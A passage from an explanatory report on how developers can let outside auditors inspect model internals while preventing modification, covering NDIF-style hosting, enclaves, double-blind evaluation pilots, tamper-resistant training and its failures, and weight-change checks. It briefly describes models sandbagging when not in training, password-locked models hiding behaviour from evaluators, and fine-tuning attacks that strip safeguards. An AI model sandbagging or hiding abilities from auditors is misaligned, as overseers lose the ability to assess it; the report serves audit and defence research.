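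Activation editing carries a similar danger. Le and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their method to bring out abilities that a developer has restricted. But if the developer also forbids activation editing, auditors lose the only method that matched fine-tuning in Le and colleagues' tests.

Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal an ability the model has. Casper and colleagues note that it needs carefully chosen settings, which developers may take weeks or months to find, so an auditor who starts from scratch may do it badly. Taylor and colleagues add that a model might perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training, and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it might answer badly so consistently that there are no good answers to reward. If a model's results do not improve, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or the training failed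 to bring it out.

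## How can a developer let outsiders compute with a model but not change it?

A developer who wants to allow inspection but not training has to keep the weights on a computer that outsiders do not control. Outsiders then describe the computation they want, and the host decides whether to run it. NDIF, the American research service, already runs openly available models this way.

### How NDIF runs an experiment

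Researchers can use NDIF's copies of models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 with a free key, according to NDIF's *Get Started* page. NDIF's *The Fabric* states that the publicly funded machines are for education and research users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Users write their experiments with NNsight, a free library that extends the common neural-network toolkit PyTorch.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example program that sends a Llama model with 8 billion weights the prompt "The truth is the", sets three activations in layer 16 to 10, and asks for the output. With this edit, the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight records the program's instructions as a graph, which is a set of operations and the connections between them, instead of carrying them out on the researcher's computer. It sends the graph to NDIF,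 whose server has already loaded the model. The server runs the layers in order, stopping to perform the researcher's operations wherever the graph refers to a value in the model. It then returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

The graph connects to the model through getters, which copy a value out of the model, and setters, which replace a value in the model with one from the graph. In the one-weight model, a getter could read the output, 6, the graph could multiply it by 1.45, and a setter could write 8.7 back. The combined graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment cannot use a value from layer 20 to change a value in layer 10 in the same pass.

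NDIF's users can read and edit the activations at every step and compute gradients. NNsight also lets them read and update a model's weights when they run it on their own computers. NDIF doesn't allow this, because many researchers share one loaded copy of each model and one person's update would affect everyone else's results. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the server prevents direct access to the weights and accepts only operations on an approved list. By design, edits to activations end with the request and the shared weights stay unchanged.

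Users can still simulate many changes to the weights by editing activations. *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, mentions adding LoRA adapters to a remote model. Because the server computes gradients, a user could train such an adapter and then send it with every request. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, lists fine-tuning among the things researchers can do without a copy of the weights. NDIF therefore protects the stored weights but does not prevent users from running altered versions of the model, which hardly matters when anyone can download the same models.

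Anthropic's internal research system, Garçon, is more permissive. Its users can attach any code to a model, so sharing one would be unsafe and each user needs a separate running copy, which is expensive. In Petals, the client's own code stays on the client's computer, so the activations have to travel there and back whenever the client edits them. NDIF does the editing on the server and can return a single number, such as the difference between the scores of two tokens. In a comparison over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second, Petals and NDIF took about equally long for ordinary runs, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. A developer with a secret model would have another reason to prefer NDIF's design, because fewer values leave the server.

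So far, NDIF has provided access only to open models, not to closed ones such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it technically feasible for companies to offer a similar interface.

### One request through an inspect-only interface

A company that let outsiders compute with its model and also wanted to prevent altered versions would have to add restrictions. Suppose an auditor has a probe for deception and wants its score on 500 prompts of 200 tokens each, along with a gradient-based estimate of how much each token contributed to the score. The probe reads a layer with 4,096 activations per token.

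The auditor sends the prompts and a graph. The host accepts the prompts only as text and looks up the embeddings itself, because an auditor who could send embeddings could send a trained prompt. The host then checks every operation in the graph against its list of allowed operations. The probe needs multiplication and addition, which are on the list. Opening a file, contacting another computer and reading a weight are not, so the graph cannot store a changed copy of the model or send the model elsewhere.

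The list does not stop an adapter, because an adapter also consists of multiplication and addition. An adapter changes the model's behaviour only when its result goes back into the model, so the host has to reject every graph that contains a setter. The auditor can still have the server multiply 6 by 1.45 and return 8.7, but no later layer receives the 8.7.

An auditor could get around this ban if the graph may call the model's own layers. They could pass the 8.7 to the next layer, pass its output to the layer after that, and so on, which would run an altered model without writing to the original. The host would have to forbid these calls too, but auditors would then lose the logit lens, which applies the model's last layer to earlier activations to see which token the model would predict at that point.

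Next, the server runs the forward and backward passes with the weights frozen. In PyTorch, freezing a weight usually means turning off gradient computation for it. The backward pass still produces gradients for the activations and embeddings, which are all the auditor needs. Freezing alone does not stop a program from overwriting a weight. The weights are protected because the graph cannot reach them. The host can confirm that they have not changed by comparing checksums from before and after the run.

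The reply contains 500 scores and 100,000 token contributions, or about 200 kilobytes at two bytes per number. If the auditor had asked for all of the layer's activations, the reply would have been 819 megabytes. A one-megabyte limit would allow the first request and block the second. The limit has to cover all of the auditor's requests combined, because someone who can choose the probe's weights can use the probe to read out one activation at a time.

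Such limits make reconstruction slow. The activations needed to solve for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of weights take up 67 megabytes. At one megabyte a day, collecting them would take more than two months, and a large model has hundreds of matrices. Bau proposes limits on outgoing data for the same purpose, along with a contractual ban on extracting weights. He wants copying a model to require the combined allowance of all users for many months or years, so that the host would notice. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, and users with a combined limit of 5 gigabytes a day would need 400 days to download it. The limits are much less effective against adapters. The edits that taught Llama-2 to follow instructions filled about a megabyte, and anyone who trains such edits on their own computer already has them and doesn't need to download them.

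After replying, the server deletes whatever the request created. Otherwise, an adapter from one request might still be attached during the next, or one auditor might find another's saved values. On a service that allows setters, deletion does little to prevent fine-tuning, because the client can resend the same adapter with each request. It is also little inconvenience to an honest auditor, who can resend the probe's 4,096 weights and perhaps a bias.

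The host also keeps a log and limits how many requests each auditor can make. The log might reveal that two accounts are each collecting a different half of the values needed to solve for a matrix. But it also shows the developer which prompts the auditors used, and the developer could train the next version of the model to do well on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside evaluation protect evaluators' privacy particularly badly.

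### What each control enforces

The table relates these controls to the three readings of a no-modification rule.

| Control | Reading it helps to enforce | Useful methods it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No access to weights from the user's graph | Stored weights must stay the same | Fine-tuning of the weights, adding noise to them, studying them directly |
| List of permitted operations | Stored weights must stay the same | Any method that needs an operation the host has not approved |
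| Text input only | No run may be altered, if the rule covers trained prompts | Searching for trained vectors that make the model fail |
| No setters and no calls to the model's layers | No run may be altered | Ablation, patching, steering, the logit lens |
| Fresh state for each request | Stored weights must stay the same, if the rule covers attached adapters | Training jobs on the server that last longer than one request |
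| Limits on returned values | No altered model may be derived | Training a sparse autoencoder on the auditor's own computer |
| Quotas and logs | No altered model may be derived | Experiments with very many runs, tests that the developer must not see |

An auditor would have to train a sparse autoencoder on the host's machines, because one layer's activations for 100 million tokens would take up 819 gigabytes. This can be done without changing the model, but the host has to let the job run for longer than a single request and store the autoencoder's weights between requests.

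The ban on setters limits clients the most, because it rules out most methods for testing whether the model uses the information a probe finds. A developer could instead permit a few fixed edits, such as setting a chosen component to zero, and still refuse arbitrary vectors. This would allow ablation, but it would also let a client change the model somewhat, by searching for a set of components whose removal makes the model stop refusing requests. Limiting each run to a few components would make that harder.

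No technical control fully enforces the ban on deriving an altered model. A client can always adjust the outputs on its own computers, and anyone who receives enough outputs can use them to train another model. The developer has to rely on a contract in these cases.

### Secure rooms

A developer could invite auditors to its own building instead of filtering requests that arrive over the internet. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) mentions scrutiny in a secure facility or under significant limits on the questions outsiders may ask. It argues that routine scrutiny will need simpler procedures and more scalable technical infrastructure.

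The developer can be less strict about what auditors see if they work in a room without a network connection. Auditors could look through gigabytes of activations as long as they left with only a few pages of results, which the developer would check before they left. This suits exploratory work, in which a researcher uses each result to decide what to try next.

Working on site protects the model from theft but not from modification. An auditor at a terminal with ordinary access to the weights can train the model as easily as at home, though the trained copy stays in the building. To prevent that, the developer needs the same software restrictions as a remote host. The auditor's tests are also exposed to the developer, because they run on its computer. Each visit takes up a room, a machine and a member of staff, while NDIF's users can submit jobs that last a fraction of a second.

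### Rehearsing on a mock model

A developer can also review the auditor's program before it runs on the real model. To write the program, the auditor can use a mock model, which has the same interface as the real one but made-up contents.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the procedure.

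1. Each organisation put its confidential asset on its own server, together with a mock version.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it, with rules about how the real assets could be used.
3. Both organisations read the code and approved it.
4. The code ran on the real assets inside a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts its memory so that the owner of the machine cannot read it. The researcher received the results.

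For safety, even the "real" assets were stand-ins. GPT-2, a small public model, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset replaced the institute's secret questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on the test.

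A developer who reviews programs this way could enforce a no-modification rule by refusing any program that contains an update step or an edit to the activations. A human reviewer can notice things that a fixed list of operations misses, such as a probe that picks out one activation at a time. But the review is slow, and research on internals rarely works at the first attempt. At 27 minutes each, ten rounds of approval would take four and a half hours.

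An auditor who rehearses on a mock also learns only whether the code works. In the experiments with password-locked models, the researchers chose which layers to edit by testing, and tests on a mock with random weights could not have shown which layers to choose. A small public model is better for rehearsing such a study. NDIF recommends that researchers develop a method locally on a small scale and then run the same code on a large remote model.

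### Secure enclaves

In the other arrangements, one side has to trust the other's computer. The enclave in the fourth step addresses this problem, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops. The chip also signs a hash of the software it has loaded, a short code that would differ if the software did. Before sending any data, both parties check that the hash matches the one they expect, a step called attestation. As long as the chip's secrets stay secret and the software has no flaws, the cloud company could read the data or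 swap the program only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer.

The parties also have to know what the software will do with their data, which is difficult if the developer's code is secret. OpenMined lets either party hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and no functions that can send data out of the enclave.

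An enclave will run an approved program even if it includes a step that updates the weights. For inspect-only access, its advantage is that neither side can secretly replace the approved program, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's word about which controls are in force. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that the hash could also expose a model that tried to alter its own weights, and that the enclave would then halt. That would work only if the enclave kept measuring the weights while it ran, because a hash taken when the software loads doesn't reflect later changes in memory.

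The first test with a secret model took place in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that outside evaluators had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in this way. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from a benchmark by the engineering consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The model ran on a Google cloud machine with one H100 processor. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

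Some of the guarantees were weaker than planned. The team would have had to rebuild Gemini from openly available components to make all of the code open to inspection, and it judged this too much work for the project. Some of Google's code therefore remained hidden without the restriction to an agreed list, which AVERI accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google was both the model's developer and the cloud provider, and its own services signed and checked the attestation, so an evaluator who did not trust Google had less protection than the general design offers.

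Neither pilot tested inspection of a model's internals. The evaluators in 2026 sent prompts and received outputs, as they could have through an ordinary API, except that their questions were kept secret. The same approval procedure could cover a program that reads activations and returns a probe's scores, but the model's design would then be harder to hide. In the 2024 pilot, the outside researcher could see all of GPT-2's architecture. The team suggested NNsight as a possible way for researchers to propose a test without learning every detail of the model.

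Enclaves slow computation by less than 5 percent, according to an Nvidia figure that both pilots' reports cite. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort. Developing the software has also been expensive. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of \$10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for work on OpenMined's software and enclaves. That money paid for general tools, so it is a poor guide to the price of a single evaluation.

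Enclaves in commercial use have had serious flaws. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems, eight of them severe, in the enclave that WhatsApp uses to run AI models on private messages. The system loaded some of its settings after taking the hash, so an insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to make the enclave run malicious code without changing the hash. An auditor who relies on attestation therefore has to know what the hash covers.

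### Objections to hosted inspection

Developers may object that this is a lot of work for outsiders' benefit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that, for models with 3 billion weights or more, researchers could send an experiment to NDIF faster than they could load the model on their own machine. That saves researchers time, but the developer has to maintain a second way of running its model. NNsight requires PyTorch, so a company whose models run on other software would have to build an equivalent. The difficulty of opening up Gemini's code suggests that this could be a large job. But a developer that studies its own models probably already has a similar internal tool, as Anthropic does with Garçon, and would mainly need to restrict what outsiders can do with it.

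Auditors complain that they see only what the developer's software returns, so a dishonest host could run a better-behaved model or alter the activations before returning them. Bau suggests that a neutral third party could host the model, with the National Science Foundation's service as the first example. The developer then has to trust the third party with its weights, which few companies have been willing to do. An enclave requires less trust from both sides, but proving that the model inside is the one the public uses is a separate problem.

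Researchers may also find any approved list too narrow, though NDIF's experience is fairly encouraging. NNsight supports all 217 of PyTorch's basic operations on arrays of numbers, and the graph format can express any experiment that researchers would normally write with PyTorch's own tools for reading and editing activations. Most of the lost flexibility would come from restrictions the developer adds, above all the ban on setters.

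A developer could avoid most of these restrictions for a small number of trusted auditors by giving each one a temporary copy of the model on the developer's own servers. The auditor could edit the copy's activations, or even train it if the developer agreed, without changing the deployed model. The developer would delete the copy afterwards. This requires a full set of processors for each auditor, and it does not help a developer who worries about what an auditor could do with an altered copy before it is deleted.

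## If a party holds the weights, can fine-tuning be prevented or detected?

Once outsiders have a readable copy of the weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer block fine-tuning by refusing to run it. Before releasing the model, the developer can try to make fine-tuning difficult, either by training the model differently or by tying the weights to particular hardware. Otherwise, it has to detect changes afterwards. Training models to resist fine-tuning has so far only delayed it, often not by much. Hardware can do more, but mainly by stopping the holder from reading or overwriting the weights.

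### Training against a simulated attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its error. In training for resistance, the developer instead looks for weights from which later training on a forbidden topic will go badly, and finds them by repeatedly simulating an attack on its own model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, TAR, which Che and colleagues later included in their tests of unlearning. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeats four steps.

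1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the forbidden topic for several updates, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how well the copy now handles the topic, and compute the gradient that would make it do worse.
3. Apply that gradient to the original model instead of the copy.
4. Add a second gradient that keeps the original's error low on ordinary text and its activations close to what they were.

Step 3 is an approximation. TAR treats the attacker's updates as a fixed shift to avoid tracing how each change to the original alters every one of them, as an exact calculation would require.

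The measure used in step 2 mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply during the attacker's first few updates, then quickly fell. Training it to make the copy's predictions as uncertain as possible worked better, and the effect eventually lasted for the whole simulated attack. They tested the finished models against up to 26 attacks and reported resistance to hundreds of updates. They excluded attackers with a large fraction of the compute needed to train the model from scratch, since these attackers could build their own model without safeguards.

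Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, had applied a similar idea to image classifiers and image generators. Their procedure alternates between simulated fine-tuning on restricted tasks and normal training on the original one. They reported that fine-tuning a protected model on a restricted task took about as much work as training a new model, or more. This is the most a defence can achieve, because an attacker can always train a new model instead. But training a new model takes little compute for a small image classifier and a great deal for a large language model, so success with small classifiers is weak evidence that the defence would work for large language models.

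### How the defences did in later tests

These defences have done much worse in independent tests. *TamperBench* tested nine kinds of attack on 21 openly available models, five of which had built-in defences. It tried 40 settings of each attack on each model and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10 percent. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1 and measured how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests. Every model scored at least 0.74 under at least one attack.

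The TAR model's worst result was 0.12 lower than the same model's without a defence, but its general knowledge score had dropped from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 updates and only 2 percent harmful data. After the researchers tuned it, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence might protect a model's safeguards from accidental damage by a customer, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove them.

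Part of the gap between the original claims and the later results comes from how testers choose the attacker's step size. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, counted how many updates models needed to answer 60 percent of a set of biology questions correctly. At four of the five step sizes they tried, a TAR model needed between 66 and 126 updates, while an undefended Llama model needed 10 to 30. At the smallest step size, the TAR model had barely improved after 510 updates, so a test at that setting alone would have made the defence look very strong. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a 2026 paper on another defence, addresses this by reporting results for each model, locked or unlocked, at its own best step size.

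Rosati and colleagues also offer a reason why resistance is hard to build in. The safe step size depends on the curvature of the error, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. The researchers designed a defence called SpecDef that raises the curvature without changing the model's outputs.

Suppose the developer of the one-weight model replaces its weight of 2 with two weights, 200 and 0.01, whose product is 2. An input of 3 still gives 6, but the gradient for the second weight is −9 × 200 = −1,800. With a step size of 0.1, that weight would jump from 0.01 to 180.01, and the output would exceed 100,000. To avoid this, the attacker has to reduce the step size to about 1/360,000. At that step size, an ordinary weight elsewhere in the model with a gradient of −9 moves by 0.000025 per update instead of 0.9.

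In their experiments, SpecDef made training break down at every step size they tried if the developer raised the curvature far enough, and the model's ordinary test results hardly changed. But someone who has the file can see the 200 and the 0.01 and multiply them again. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo a broad class of methods that slow training in this way. The work this takes grows in proportion to the model's size. They recommend such methods for preventing accidental misuse and say protection against determined attackers will need a different principle.

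### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also leave a dangerous subject out of the original training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of reviving knowledge the model already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter first searched documents for keywords connected with biological weapons. More than 90 percent contained too few to need further review. A small classifier then screened the rest and removed those it classified as dangerous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the keyword search, about 8 percent of the main training set. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training, and the models trained on filtered data did about as well on unrelated tests as the model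 trained on unfiltered data.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology text, over as many as 10,000 updates. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that diverts a model's activations. No defence added after training had done nearly as well. But 305 million tokens is only about 0.06 percent of what the models were originally trained on, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so a well-funded attacker could do far more fine-tuning.

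Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Filtering only helps stop a model from regaining knowledge that the developer can recognise and leave out of the training data, so it would not stop an evaluator from training a model to comply with requests it used to refuse.

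Other researchers have tried to remove the knowledge more precisely. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. In its largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after an unlearning method called RMU. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) steers the unwanted knowledge into a set of weights that the developer can delete. Attackers needed as many updates to restore the knowledge as they did after strict filtering.

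In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical documents from the training data. After every 50 ordinary updates, they made one update that *raised* the model's error on some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each finished model had to be trained on before its error on such papers fell to that of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

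| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Filtered, then RMU | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, recovery took about 20 times as much training with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression's advantage grew with model size. The model also became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The absolute numbers are still small, since 2.09 million tokens is about one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20 billion the largest model was originally trained on.

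The table also seems to contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because filtering alone resisted fine-tuning for only about 100,000 tokens. The two studies used models of different sizes and different standards for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which may improve as soon as the model learns the vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, and left out those that other models could answer without seeing the question. A claim that a model "resists 10,000 steps" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

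Two re-tests of O'Brien and colleagues' models make this clearer. In Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' experiments, the strictly filtered model reached 60 percent after about 126 updates at the largest step size, but had not reached it after 510 updates at a smaller one. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its outputs, then fine-tuned it for 293 updates. The table gives the percentage of biology questions that the models then answered correctly.

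| Model | Questions used in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3 | 54.0 |

The paper concludes that filtering may give little or no resistance once one accounts for such rescaling. Its results on the training questions support this, but those questions also reward memorising. On the other questions, rescaling closed only about 60 percent of the gap. The experiment was also short and used three runs per model.

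Their theoretical argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it quickly. In the one-weight model, the weight of 2 contains no information about the target of 9, yet one update with a step size of 1/9 changes the weight to exactly 3. A developer who has removed every relevant document therefore still has no guarantee about how long relearning will take.

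### Encrypted weights

In all of these cases, the holder can fine-tune the model because they can read the file. A developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights before sending them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company could run its model on a customer's premises without sharing it with the customer. The method uses secure enclaves, as OpenMined did in its evaluation pilots, and adds a condition for releasing the decryption key.

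1. The developer encrypts the weights, delivers the file and keeps the key in a separate key service.
2. The holder starts an enclave. The hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the approved program. If they match, it releases the key to that enclave only.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights in memory that the holder's own operating system cannot read.

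Only the approved program can obtain the key, so copying the encrypted file gains the holder nothing. Although the file is on their disk, they have the same access as someone who sends requests to a remote host. They can fine-tune the model only if the approved program allows it, so the developer still needs the restrictions that a remote host would impose.

The graphics processor needs protection too, because it computes with the weights. Some processors, such as Nvidia's H100, can decrypt data themselves and switch off their debugging features while they run. But a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is too much for one 80-gigabyte processor, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover the security of connections between processors. They discuss only ordinary use of a model, and mention interpretability research and fine-tuning as separate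 applications.

Unlike a remote client, the holder also has physical possession of the machine. For the top two of its five security levels for model weights, which should withstand the most capable state attackers, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends enclaves when they are available and requires them to include protection against physical attacks. An evaluator is unlikely to open a processor to extract a secret, but a foreign intelligence service that breaks into the evaluator's office might.

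### Weights built into a chip

A manufacturer can go further and build the weights into a chip's circuits. An ordinary processor keeps the 2 of the one-weight model in memory, where a program can replace it with 2.9. If the wiring itself multiplies by 2, no program can change the weight.

The model can still change, because a chip needs some writable memory for its activations and can have more for an adapter. With the 0.9 in that memory, the chip multiplies the input 3 by 2 in its fixed circuits, adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and returns 8.7. Taalas makes such chips and advertises support for LoRA adapters on its first one, which has Llama 3.1 8B built in. This makes commercial sense, because without adapters a customer would have to buy new hardware to specialise the model or correct a fault.

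The owner could find an adapter without gradients by using evolution strategies, which need only forward passes. To make the chip enforce a no-modification rule, a developer would have to leave out the adapter memory and prevent the owner from editing activations between layers. The owner could still train something that processes the chip's final outputs.

### Checking for a change

A developer may want to confirm that an evaluator did not alter the copy of the model it received, while an evaluator may want to confirm that customers use the same model it audited. The table lists five checks that either party could try after the fact.

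| Check | What a pass establishes | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight file | The file is identical to the original | An adapter loaded beside it, or a second copy |
| Hardware attestation | An enclave started with the approved software | Anything that runs elsewhere or loads after the measurement |
| Recomputing sampled outputs | The sampled outputs fit the agreed model | Runs outside the sample |
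| Zero-knowledge proof | One particular output came from the agreed weights | Runs for which nobody asked for a proof |
| Statistical comparison of outputs | The tester found no difference on the chosen prompts | Differences that appear only on other prompts |

Changing a single bit of a weight file completely changes its hash, and hashing is fast. A program that hashes one gigabyte per second takes 140 seconds to process the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-weight model.

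A matching hash proves only that the inspected file is identical to the one the developer supplied. If an evaluator attaches an adapter that raises a weight's effective value from 2 to 2.9, the file still contains 2 and the hash still matches. The evaluator could also train a second copy and present the untouched one for inspection. Checking a machine later can't prove that a readable file was never copied to another machine, so a developer who has handed over such a file has to rely on the evaluator's word or a contract.

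An evaluator has a similar problem when the developer supplies the hash. The developer can hash the audited file while its servers load a different one. Hashes can also raise false alarms. If the developer serves the model with its weights rounded to save memory, the hashes won't match even if the behaviour is almost the same.

**Attestation** uses a signed measurement to connect the hash to a running machine. For the developer, it works best when the weights are also encrypted, because the holder then has no readable second copy to train. For the evaluator, the public service would also have to run in enclaves. The evaluator could then connect as an ordinary customer, request the signed measurement and compare it with the one from the audit.

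Most of the work is again in reviewing the software, because the enclave slows computation very little, according to Nvidia. The flaw in WhatsApp's enclave showed that the measurement has to include everything that affects the model's behaviour, which here means the weights, adapters and standing instructions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker who obtained the hardware's private key could also forge the signatures.

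**Recomputation.** If a service records its inputs, outputs and the random numbers it used to choose tokens, a checker with a trusted copy of the model can repeat some of the runs. Checking 1 percent of the runs adds about 1 percent to the computation, or less, because the checker already has the full text of each answer and can process all of its tokens in one forward pass. If a different model produced k of the outputs, the chance that a random 1 percent sample includes at least one of them is

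1 − 0.99ᵏ

This is 63 percent for 100 such outputs and 95 percent for 300. The service has to be unaware of which runs the checker will repeat, or it could use the right model only for those.

Different processors round numbers slightly differently, so the checker has to accept small discrepancies. If the trusted copy gives 6.00 and the service reports 5.99, the difference may come from rounding or from a tiny change to a weight. This makes a lightly fine-tuned model harder to detect from a single output, although a consistent shift over many outputs would still be suspicious.

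A developer who doubts an evaluator's alarming result can run the same prompts on the original weights to see whether the result came from the model or from something the evaluator did to it. This recomputation can't show that the evaluator never trained a copy, because nobody has to record the training runs. An evaluator who doubts that the public service runs the audited weights needs a third party to check. The third party must hold those weights and be independent of the developer, an arrangement few developers are likely to accept.

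A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the right model without giving anyone the weights. It first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to specific weights without revealing them. When it later provides an output, it includes a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without learning more about the weights than the output itself may reveal.

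Making the proof takes a lot of computation because it has to cover all the arithmetic in a run, and a 70-billion-weight model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for each token. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tools such as enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably have to become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

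An evaluator could reduce the computation needed by asking for proofs of only a few outputs, chosen after the service has answered. This would be as likely to catch a substitution as recomputation, and no outsider would need the weights. Such proofs are less useful to a developer checking an evaluator. They can confirm that a reported result came from the original weights, but not that the evaluator left every copy unchanged.

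Even without the developer's help, an evaluator can send the same prompts to the audited model and the public service and compare the answers. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single difference doesn't show that the models differ. If the audited model answers "yes" to a question 50 percent of the time and the public one does so 60 percent of the time, the evaluator needs about 390 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. If the public model answered "yes" 52 percent of the time, the evaluator would need about 9,800 from each. Short answers are cheap, and using many different prompts makes it more likely that at least one reveals a large difference.

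A difference doesn't always mean the weights have changed, because the public service may have different standing instructions, an output filter or a different randomness setting. The evaluator has to match these or have the developer switch them off.

A model may have been changed even if a test finds no difference in its outputs. For the input 3, the one-weight model returns 9 whether someone has raised its weight to 3 or added a trained 1.5 to its input, and an evaluator can distinguish the two changes only by testing another input. In an extreme case, a developer could serve a password-locked model that behaves exactly like the audited one until a prompt contains the password. An evaluator who doesn't know the password could send millions of prompts without noticing.

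Access to internals would make the comparison more sensitive. A single run produces thousands of activations for every token, and a small change to the weights may alter many of them without changing any word of the answer. Public services don't return activations, so the developer would have to provide them from its production servers, and the evaluator would need attestation or something like it to confirm their source. Developers also replace their models regularly, so an evaluator who wants to know what customers are using would have to repeat the comparison after each update, or at times the developer cannot predict.

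## What must a contract say to allow inspection and forbid modification?

Where technical controls and later checks are not enough, the developer depends on the other party's promise, which must define what counts as a modified model. Most public definitions are in licences for downloadable models, which are written to permit modification under certain conditions.

### How licences define a modified model

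Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which apply to its downloadable Gemma models other than Gemma 4, define "Model Derivative" in unusual detail. The term means any modification to Gemma, any work "based on Gemma", or any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The last category covers distillation (training one model to imitate another), whether the new model learns from Gemma's outputs or from its intermediate values. The outputs themselves are not derivatives. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* define the term the same way.

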